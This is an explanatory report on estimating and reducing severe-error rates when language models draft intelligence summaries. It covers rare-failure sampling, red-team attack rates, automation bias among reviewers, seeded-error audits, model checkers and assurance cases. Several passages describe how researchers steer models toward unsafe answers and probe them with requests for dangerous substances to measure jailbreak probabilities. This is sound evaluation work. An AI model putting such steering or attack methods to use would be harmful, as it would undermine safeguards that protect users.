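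In general, with $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ for the probabilities that the original and modified models give to output $x$, and $h(x)$ equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ runs of the modified model is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this to five fairly small open models. They collected examples of safe and unsafe answers, calculated the average difference between the model's activations (its internal numbers) on the two sets, and added that difference to the activations while the model wrote. They searched for a version of the model unsafe enough to fail often but close enough to the original to keep the weights manageable.

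On 313 harmful requests, importance sampling matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary runs per request while using 10 to 20 times fewer runs. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 runs. In a test of hallucination with 20 leading questions and two of the models, it did at least as well as ordinary sampling at every sample size, though it helped less than with rarer failures.

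The very low estimates are less trustworthy. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, so ordinary sampling can't confirm estimates far below that, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests on which the ordinary runs had found no failures. The method can also miss a kind of failure that the modification doesn't make more common. If the modified model often writes "uranium" but still seldom confuses the *Marisol* with the *Marisol II*, a modest number of runs may give an estimate that looks precise but leaves out most of the confusion between ships.

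The method needs an automated judge that can recognise each failure. It also needs access to the model's weights, so a staff can't use it on most commercial services. The result is a failure rate for only one exact wording of a request. When Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless rewordings of each request, the failure probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one wording therefore can't replace sampling many requests.

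Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) addresses the opposite problem, in which the model always gives the same answer to a given request but only a few requests trigger a wrong one. The failure they study is the model producing one particular token. One group of their methods searches for inputs that trigger this token and uses importance sampling to correct for the search. If the search finds none, the estimate will probably be zero, possibly only because the search was poor.

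One way to estimate how often a model will produce a particular token, without needing an example of the failure, is to record the model's activations on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to them, and calculate how much of that distribution would produce the token. One version splits each set of activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 1,000 inputs yield a million artificial cases. This version assumes that the two parts are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that when they are not, the method tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events.

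Parulekar and Liu propose estimating a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-million event can be split into six successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, and a program can estimate each step from a moderate sample. They tested this on tiny models with one, two and four layers, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat the recombination method on two of the models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could win because it tends to overestimate, a bias that a safety official might prefer. But all this work concerns a single next token in very small models, and a false claim about cargo can take thousands of forms.

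### Forecasting from the worst requests

A test of 1,000 requests may produce no failures and still show which requests are most likely to fail, if the evaluator measures each request's chance of failure instead of recording whether it passed once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used the riskiest requests in a small test to forecast how risky the riskiest requests would be in a much larger deployment.

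They relied on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate hundred-year floods. If $Q(n)$ is the failure probability that one request in $n$ exceeds, they assumed that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that a program fits to the ten riskiest requests in the test. The following figures are invented.

| Requests | Failure probability exceeded by one of them | Source |
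|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The measured probabilities are $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$. The exponent's magnitude shrinks by a third each time the number of requests grows tenfold, so the formula gives $10^{-2.7}$ and $10^{-1.8}$ for the next two tenfold increases.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. Some missed by far more, so the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were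 too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the tested requests.

A staff can treat a forecast that may be wrong by a factor of 50 as a warning that failures are likely, but not as an upper bound. The forecast depends on ten data points, which would change with another test set, and assumes that future requests come from the same source as the test. Jones and colleagues never checked a forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test.

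Measuring the failure probabilities also takes a lot of work. In most of the experiments, the researchers directly calculated the probability of one fixed sentence. In a more realistic one, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and searched them for a keyword. Their forecasts for the worst request were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. An intelligence staff can't find a false statement about cargo by searching for a keyword, so a test of that size would need at least a million grader decisions.

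Angell and colleagues made similar predictions using their less compute-intensive estimates. They made estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests and used them to predict accurately how the worst of the remaining 70% would behave. The test was fairly easy because the larger group was only a little over twice the size of the smaller one. The random split also almost certainly put rewordings of the same question in both groups, so the result is better evidence about new wordings than about new questions.

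### Why attacks give no rate

A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Suppose a red team writes 400 false reports, and 12 of them (3%) make the model state as fact that a ship carries missiles. The 3% is the success rate of that team's attempts. A more skilled team might have reached 10% against the same model, and a less diligent one might have found nothing. To estimate the failure rate in use from these results, the evaluator would also need to know how often each false report will arrive, which is the weight $w(x)$ in the earlier formula.

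Jones and colleagues point out that a deliberate search for failures can find one too rare to matter in practice, or miss a common one by testing the wrong kind of input. A search that finds no failures doesn't bound the failure rate, however many attempts it included, because the rule of three applies only to requests drawn at random from the operational profile.

When an enemy is trying to cause failures, the failure rate may be the wrong measure. A false report that fools the model will almost never appear until the enemy discovers it, and the enemy can then send it as often as it wants. The staff should fix the 12 failures without waiting for an estimate of how often they will occur.

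Reports of real incidents also lack this denominator. Pan and colleagues use such reports to classify causes but not to calculate rates, because hardly anyone records how much the systems were used. Their example is a set of 479 cases between 2017 and 2019 in which self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. The four companies ranked differently by number of cases than by cases per mile. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but once Pan and colleagues allowed for the uneven spread of cases over time, they could not distinguish the fall from zero. An intelligence staff that finds two severe errors in June and four in July should check how many reports it produced each month before it concludes that the model got worse.

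## Measuring the error that remains after checking

Someone normally reviews a summary before a commander acts on it, so the error rates in the earlier tests are rates for drafts. The commander needs the rate for reports that have passed review. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises armed forces to consider the person and the machine as a single system. If $e$ is the share of drafts with a severe error and $c$ is the catch rate, meaning the share of those errors that reviewers find and fix, the remaining error rate is

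$$r = e(1-c)$$

If 3% of drafts contain a severe error and reviewers catch 80% of these errors, 0.6% of reports still have one after review, or three of the 500 issued each month. If reviewers catch 50%, 1.5% of reports still have one, or seven or eight a month.

Reviewers can also introduce errors, for instance by deleting a correct warning about two unopened containers. If they do this to a share $a$ of the sound drafts, the formula becomes

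$$r = e(1-c) + (1-e)a$$

If checking catches 80% of faulty drafts but introduces an error into one sound draft in 500, the share of reports with errors after checking rises from 0.6% to about 0.8%, which is four reports a month.

The catch rate is an average over different kinds of error. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of false statements but only 40% of omissions. If three quarters of the severe errors are omissions, roughly as in the medical notes described earlier, and the rest are false statements, the overall catch rate for severe errors is 52.5%. *For the record*, a review of research on automated note-taking in healthcare, suggests that omissions may be harder to catch.

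### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy justifies. A reviewer may approve a false claim because the model wrote it, or overlook a missing fact because the model didn't mention it. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants then usually received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

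People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. People who had done well in practice rounds changed their answers less often. In the harder rounds, participants changed their answers about 3.4 percentage points more often. Those rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the study can't isolate the effect of time pressure. Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right.

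Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They report that across all trials, including those in which the AI's advice was correct, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, and these are the figures to compare with a reviewer's miss rate.

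The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion far more common than bias. That figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, and to count keeping that answer as rejecting the advice. The cadets did five easier rounds each, and 44% of all rounds had AI advice, which gives about 519 trials with advice. The analysis covers 516 trials, or nearly all of them. The 8.3% may be too low for a similar reason, because wrong advice sometimes matched an answer that was already wrong.

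Displayed confidence had a clearer effect. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Civilians hardly reacted to the difference. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behavior as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the experiment assigned the label separately from the accuracy of the advice, so the cadets could not use the label to judge whether the advice was right. Displaying an untested confidence score could therefore mislead a staff's most careful reviewers.

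### Checking text from language models

Editing AI-drafted replies to patients is closer to checking a summary than identifying aircraft is. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, summarized in PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

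Other studies found much higher catch rates.

| Text and reviewers | Errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients, 20 doctors | Four faulty drafts out of 18 | 25% to 35% |
| Emergency discharge notes, six doctors | One invented set of procedures | Five of six doctors caught it |
| Notes from speech-recognition software | Errors that mattered to care | About 88% |

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes the emergency case, in which the model reported a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and only the least experienced doctor left them in. The 88% is calculated from *For the record*, which reports that review cut significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition errors are probably easier to catch because misheard words often look wrong in context. If the intelligence staff caught errors at the rate doctors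 did in patient messages, they would still issue 10 or 11 reports a month with a severe error.

Doctors trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. In a randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course diagnosed six invented cases in 75 minutes. They could consult advice from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice had no planted errors. Their scores may have fallen further on the three cases with faulty advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors given faulty advice would have done better unaided.

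Expertise helps people catch errors, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

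Working analysts may be more careful than experiments on automation bias suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Most of the nine used paid online workers, or experts doing unfamiliar tasks, while all four that found no bias used experts doing tasks from their own field. However, the doctors who missed errors in the patient messages were also doing a familiar task.

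The effort needed to correct an error also affects whether reviewers fix it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions while labeling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when that took extra effort, or when they had a favorable view of AI. Similarly, an intelligence reviewer may fix a wrong date if it takes one click, but leave an error about the ship's cargo if correcting it means rewriting a paragraph.

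*Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent writing makes automation bias worse, though many people expect it to. A staff could test this by giving some reviewers an error in polished prose and others the same error in plain notes. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* describes related research at the Wharton business school, in which users relied on a model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The article found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects its users.

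Reviewers may also become less careful as a model improves. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose an update cuts severe errors in drafts from 3% to 1%, but reviewers relax and catch 50% of them instead of 80%. The rate of severe errors remaining after review falls only from 0.6% to 0.5%.

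### Measuring the catch rate

A staff can't learn its catch rate from the corrections that reviewers make, because it doesn't know how many errors they missed. It can plant errors, a method called seeding. In the running example, the staff could do this over three months:

1. Graders check 60 drafts thoroughly, and an evaluator puts one severe error into each.
2. The evaluator mixes these drafts into the 1,500 that reviewers handle in that time, without telling the reviewers which they are.
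3. The software records how long each reviewer spends on a draft, which sources they open and what they change.
4. A controller with a list of the seeded drafts stops each one after review, so that no planted error reaches a commander.
5. Graders who don't know who reviewed each draft decide whether the reviewer fixed the error.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of scientific papers in which the researchers had changed numbers, reversed trends, and strengthened claims beyond what the results supported. The same list of error types would work for intelligence reports, where a strengthened claim might change "may be carrying" to "is carrying". The staff should add omissions to the list, and match the mix of errors to the severe ones that graders found in real drafts.

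If reviewers catch 48 of the 60 errors, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 68% to 88%. The remaining rate combines this uncertainty with that of the original test. If graders found $x$ errors in $n$ reports and reviewers missed $y$ of $k$ planted errors, an approximate interval runs from the estimate divided by $F$ to the estimate multiplied by $F$, where

$$F = \exp\left(1.96\sqrt{\frac1x - \frac1n + \frac1y - \frac1k}\right)$$

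With 6 errors in 200 reports and 12 misses out of 60, $F$ is about 2.55. The remaining rate of 0.6% could therefore be from 0.2% to 1.5%, or about one to eight reports a month. The formula treats every planted error as independent, so the interval should be wider if a few reviewers handle most of the drafts or the same error appears in several drafts.

Recording how long checking takes is important because a high catch rate may require more time than the staff has. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies to patients in which access to AI drafts increased the time doctors spent reading and did not change the time they spent replying. If analysts catch 80% of errors in 40 minutes but have only ten minutes per report during a crisis, the staff also needs to measure the catch rate at ten minutes.

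### How planted errors can mislead

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, because the sentences around a real error often agree with it. If an evaluator changes one word in a finished report, the other sentences will contradict the change. To avoid this, the evaluator can reuse drafts in which the model made an error during testing, or rewrite the whole passage to fit the planted error.

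Frequent errors also keep reviewers alert. The experiments with doctors and radiologists put errors in 22% to 50% of the cases, whereas severe errors affect 3% of the staff's drafts. The 60 seeded drafts would raise the number of severe errors reviewers see over three months from about 45 to about 105. Seeding fewer errors over a longer period reduces the distortion but delays the result.

The staff should probably tell reviewers that the programme plants errors, since reviewers might stop trusting their managers if they found out themselves. Reviewers who know about the programme may also check more carefully. This is useful, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the programme continues.

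Graders can check for these distortions by re-examining some ordinary drafts from before and after review. If reviewers caught 80% of the planted errors but only three of the six real ones, the gap could be due to chance. The staff would still have reason to collect more real errors before relying on the 80% figure.

### A second model as checker

Automated graders can be used to find errors as well as measure them, so a staff might add a second model to check each draft. Suppose the human reviewer misses 20% of severe errors and the second model misses 30%. If the misses are independent, both miss 6% of severe errors, and the rate of severe errors remaining after checking falls from 0.6% to 0.18%, or about one report a month.

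Misses usually aren't independent. The classic evidence is the experiment with 27 versions of a program, mentioned earlier, which Knight and Leveson reported in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They tested whether programs written separately would fail independently, and rejected that assumption at the 99% confidence level, according to Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software.

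Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. They had limited their original conclusion to the one problem the programmers worked on. The experiment showed that nobody should assume independence without testing it, but it did not show that a second version is useless.

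Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Models agreed more often if they came from the same developer, had the same underlying architecture or were both highly accurate. Part of this agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A staff that replaces a weak checker with a stronger one may catch more errors overall, but the new checker may be less independent of the model it checks than the staff expected.

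*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that the models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from the same questions. Correlated forecast errors also somewhat overstate how much models share faulty reasoning. If two models both give an event a sensible 60% chance and it doesn't happen, both have the same error, although neither reasoned badly. In the test of repeated errors described earlier, a second model seldom made the same error as the first, so how much models share errors depends heavily on the task and the measure.

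The cost of correlation is easy to calculate. If the reviewer misses a share $m_1$ of errors, the second model misses $m_2$, and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$m_1m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

| Correlation between misses | Errors both miss | Remaining rate | Reports a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0.18% | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 11% | 0.32% | 1.6 |
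| 0.5 | 15% | 0.46% | 2.3 |
| 0.76 (the maximum here) | 20% | 0.60% | 3.0 |

When the correlation is at its maximum, the second model misses every error the reviewer misses, so it adds nothing. A staff can estimate the correlation by running the model on the same 60 seeded drafts and counting how many of the reviewer's 12 misses the model catches.

This table assumes that the reviewer works as carefully as before. If the model highlights suspicious claims, the reviewer may stop reading the others closely. Suppose the model flags 70% of severe errors and the reviewer fixes 95% of the flagged ones, but the reviewer's catch rate on the rest drops from 80% to 40%. The combined catch rate is then

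$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 78.5\%$$

which is slightly worse than the reviewer alone. To avoid this, the reviewer could finish a first reading before seeing the flags.

Showing users other models' opinions can also help, as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* found in a randomized trial with 72 doctors. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases. Half also saw its accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating of three models from different families. Their scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's. They received both aids together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The test also favoured the traffic light because people had planted the errors, and the three models had less reason to share those than mistakes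 ChatGPT made itself.

### Checking the links

Many systems link each claim to its source so that a reviewer can check it. In the European broadcasters' test described earlier, 31% of answers had significant sourcing problems. An intelligence system that cites passages from its own files may do better or worse, so its evaluator should measure how often the cited passages support the claims.

In an invented example, graders check 200 claims. The system gives a link for 180 of them, and 162 of those links support the claim. For the 18 claims whose links fail, the graders find support elsewhere in the files for 12 and none for six. The link failure rate is 10%, but only a third of those failures involve an unsupported claim. The others still waste reviewers' time, and reviewers may learn from them to dismiss links that don't match.

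A correct link protects the commander only if someone opens it. At 30 seconds a link, opening the links for all 20,000 claims would take about 167 hours a month. A reviewer with ten minutes for a report could open 20 of its 40 links. A reviewer who chose those links at random and recognised 90% of mismatches would catch 45% of false claims. Starting with the claims that could change the decision would be better, because severe errors by definition occur in those claims.

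The evidence on effort suggests that reviewers may not open many links unless someone requires it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. It also cites evidence that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, and an unopened link could have the same effect. The software can record which links each reviewer opens and for how long. If reviewers open only 5% of the links, the staff shouldn't count the links as a check. The software could also display the cited passage next to the claim, so reviewers can read it without clicking. Neither measure will reveal omissions, because a missing claim has no link.

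### Comparison with unaided analysts

Analysts who work without AI also misread manifests and leave things out. In the emergency study, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions. The researchers then checked 36 notes that doctors had written by hand for the same cases, and 21 left out the same item. They took this to mean that the missing items were not very important. The comparison also shows that judging AI drafts against a perfect summary can make the system look worse than the realistic alternative.

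If unaided analysts and their usual reviewers issue a share $h$ of reports with a severe error, AI with review is more accurate when

$$c > 1 - \frac{h}{e}$$

With $e = 3\%$ and $h = 1\%$, reviewers of AI drafts have to catch more than 67% of the severe errors. The 80% catch rate in the seeding example would be high enough, but the 25% to 35% that doctors achieved with patient messages would not. AI drafting could also be the better choice because it saves time. If analysts need two hours to write a summary and 40 minutes to review one, 500 summaries take about 330 hours instead of 1,000, and the staff could use some of the time saved for a second review or for reports that nobody now has time to read.

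A fair comparison of analysts working with and without AI gives both groups the same sources and total hours, and assigns analysts and requests at random. If each analyst works both ways, the requests must be different each time. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases twice on the same day, first without AI and then with it, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the cases again. The graders shouldn't know which reports involved AI. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes German experiments in which people rated identical texts lower when they were labeled as AI-written.

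The comparison would be very slow on ordinary requests. If severe errors affected 1% of one group's reports and 0.6% of the other's, the staff would need about 7,800 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. On difficult requests with known contents, where the rates might be 10% and 5%, they would need about 430 in each group. The staff would then have to state that the result applies only to difficult requests, since the other group could have fewer severe errors on routine shipping.

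A third set of reports, written by the model with no review, would show whether the reviewers are helping. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed cases with or without access to a language model. Those with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access. Access to the model therefore gave doctors almost none of the improvement they could have had by using its answers. Without the model-only results, the trial would have made the model seem of little use.

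## Assuring a system before and during use

A trial that compares analysts with and without AI covers one model, one prompt and one group of reviewers over a few months. A commander who has to approve the system needs reasons to think the result will still hold next month, and a way to find out when it no longer does. Assurance means collecting, testing and updating those reasons.

### What each method can show

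Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. It works well on the ordinary software around a language model. Suppose the program that handles the staff's summaries must never send one unless a named reviewer has approved its exact text. The rule holds at the start, when the program has sent nothing. The developers then prove that each action the program permits preserves the rule if it held beforehand. The rule therefore holds after any number of actions, whatever the model writes. If users could edit an approved summary without losing the approval, the proof would fail at that action, revealing the gap to the developers.

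Software can also control the form of the model's output. Before drawing each token, the program sets to zero the probability of any token that would break the required format. This can guarantee that every claim carries the number of a passage in the prompt, but not that the passage supports the claim, because nobody has a mathematical definition of "support" that a proof could use. Checking every possible summary in advance is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{1410}$ different texts of 300 tokens.

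Proofs about plans have a similar limit. Developers could prove that a route checker rejects every truck heavier than the limit on file for a bridge. But if the file wrongly lists a 30-tonne bridge at 50 tonnes, the checker will approve a 40-tonne fuel truck even though it is working as specified.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats formal methods as a complement to physical testing, because testers can no longer test many AI components comprehensively.

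A runtime check examines each output while the system is in use and switches to a simpler, more trusted fallback if the output fails. Aircraft engineers do this by keeping a simple controller ready to take over from a complex one. For the staff's summaries, the check might require every number, date and ship's name in a claim to appear in the passage it cites. If a claim failed, an analyst would write the summary by hand. "Loaded on 13 May" would fail this check if the note gives 3 May, but "inspectors opened two containers" would pass if the note contains the number two.

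Suppose the check stops 40% of drafts with a severe error and 8% of sound ones. Of the month's 500 drafts, it would stop six of the 15 faulty ones and about 39 of the 485 sound ones. Analysts would spend about 90 hours rewriting those 45 summaries, at two hours each, and nine faulty drafts would still go to the reviewers. Their errors could be harder to catch than average, since they have already passed one check. A second language model would be a cheaper but worse fallback, because it might repeat the first model's mistake.

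| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | The surrounding software always follows a rule, such as requiring approval | That a summary is true or complete |
| Statistical testing | How often errors occur on requests like those in the test | Very low error rates, or performance on unfamiliar requests |
| Adversarial testing | That a particular failure is possible | How often it will occur, or that no others exist |
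| Runtime checks with a fallback | That no output breaks the rules a program can check | That an output which obeys the rules is right |
| Monitoring | Whether the error rate in use has changed | Rare failures, or a change that began last week |

### An assurance case for routine summaries

An assurance case combines such results into a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The claim states what the system will achieve and under what conditions. The evidence consists of test results, proofs and records, and the argument explains why it supports the claim. The case also lists doubts, which are reasons the claim could be false even if all the evidence is accurate.

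The staff first has to choose a standard. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the British Ministry of Defence rulebook known as JSP 936, suggests one. Where AI replaces existing technology or human decisions, a team may be able to argue that the AI is no riskier than what it replaces. In the running example, unaided analysts and their reviewers issue severe errors in 1% of reports.

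The staff could then claim that no more than 1% of reviewed summaries contain a severe error, if the summaries cover routine shipping and port activity and are used only to decide whether to request a port search. The claim excludes contradictory sources because the system handles them badly. It also excludes decisions to board a ship because 200 reports with no catastrophic errors can't rule out a catastrophic error rate of just under 1.5%.

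| Step in the argument | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Few drafts contain a severe error | 1 in 140 routine test drafts, so probably no more than 3.9% | The test used peacetime requests |
| Reviewers catch most of these errors | 48 of 60 planted errors, so they probably miss no more than 32% | Reviewers may read routine drafts less carefully |
| The model receives only routine requests | A proof that the software obeys each request's label | Analysts may label requests wrongly |
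| Conditions stay as they were in the test | A fixed model version and monthly spot checks | The vendor may withdraw that version |

The best estimate of the error rate after review is 0.7% × 20%, or 0.14%, but if both rates are at the top of their intervals, the error rate is 3.9% × 32%, or about 1.2%. The evidence therefore doesn't quite support the claim. The main weakness is the small number of routine drafts in the test, which the staff can increase. If graders mark another 60 and find no severe errors, the 3.9% falls to 2.8% and the product to 0.9%. That would take about 11 hours. The staff should commit to 60 beforehand and accept the result, because grading until the answer looks good would bias it. If graders find one severe error among the 60, the product would be 1.1%, and the case would still fail.

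The doubt about labels matters because wrong labels can lead to severe errors. Of the 500 monthly requests, 150 are not routine. If analysts label 10% of those as routine, the model will write 15 summaries it shouldn't. At the error rates measured earlier, those 15 would contain an average of about 1.25 severe errors before review, compared with 2.5 in all 350 routine drafts. The proof about the software doesn't rule out this problem, because the software would be correctly following wrong labels, so the staff needs to test the labeling as well.

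### The risk of arguing for a conclusion

Critics say assurance cases invite confirmation bias. The team that writes the case usually wants approval, so it looks for supporting evidence and stops when it has enough. A well-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. One Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious fire hazards.

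Defenders of written cases reply that the bias exists without them too. An official who approves a system after seeing one slide of benchmark scores has also relied on favourable evidence, and critics have less to examine. With a written case, anyone can ask for the data behind the 32% or point out that all the test requests came from peacetime. The usual remedy is to give the case to people who gain nothing from approval and ask them to disprove its claim. They should also agree in advance on which results would stop the project.

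This reply is convincing only if those people are independent and have enough time. The Nimrod had a safety case, which falsely reassured people. There is little experimental evidence on whether reading assurance cases improves officials' decisions, so a staff shouldn't treat having one as a safeguard in itself. The calculation above failed, and it was useful because failure was possible.

### What defence rules require

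Operational testing means testing a system under realistic conditions with the people who will use it. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), better known as Manual 5000.101, sets procedures for AI-enabled systems. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that developers never see. This data must allow for erroneous inputs and include conditions absent from the training data. Testers must also evaluate the model together with the people and software around it, consider the consequences of its errors, and continue testing after the system enters service.

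An intelligence staff could usefully follow all of this, but the manual does not require it because generative AI is explicitly excluded. The department intends to update the manual when test procedures for generative AI mature. The February 2025 guidebook, which covers testing during development, also leaves the emerging problems of generative AI to future releases.

The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has tried to fill part of the gap. CDAO (2024) gives testers four frameworks, which cover the model, how people work with it, its integration with other systems and its performance in operations. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced a separate toolkit for generative AI, with 33 additional tools and a guide for deciding whether the technology suits the task. Both announcements were still on the office's website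 in July 2026. They offer advice to project teams but don't set an error rate that a system must meet.

JSP 936 goes further because it applies to every British defence project that includes AI. Teams must monitor the system's performance and must not adopt AI where the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk. Under the directive, some systems can tolerate individual wrong outputs if the overall result is acceptable. The directive uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. This distinction matters for intelligence work because having an expert check outputs that support important or risky decisions is only recommended.

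A cover note describes JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, as an ideal that many teams can't yet meet. Those teams are supposed to understand the risk and plan how to comply. In 2025, the ministry called the directive the principal policy framework for AI. By then, each major organisation in the ministry had appointed a senior officer responsible for AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The ministry promises a review at least every two years, so one is due by November 2026.

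The status of the American rules is less certain. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that issued Manual 5000.101 to cut its staff by about half. The acceleration strategy of January 2026 then created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements that don't come from statute (Kane and Chaudhry, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, 2026). Because the manual is a department rule that rests partly on statutes, the board could presumably waive some of the manual's procedures but not the testing that the law requires. Anyone who relies on the manual should check for waivers and a later edition.

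For language models, the waivers may matter less than the loss of staff, because the manual never covered these models and people are still needed to write the missing procedures and help project teams apply them. An audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

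### Faster fielding or more testing

Supporters of faster fielding argue that users discover the problems with these tools and their best uses only by trying them. Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up in 2023 to study generative AI, recommended rapid pilots with embedded test teams. According to CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*, procurement processes designed for hardware were obstructing the continuous testing that generative AI needs. The task force also wanted secure tools to spread quickly to give staff an alternative to commercial chatbots, where they might enter sensitive information.

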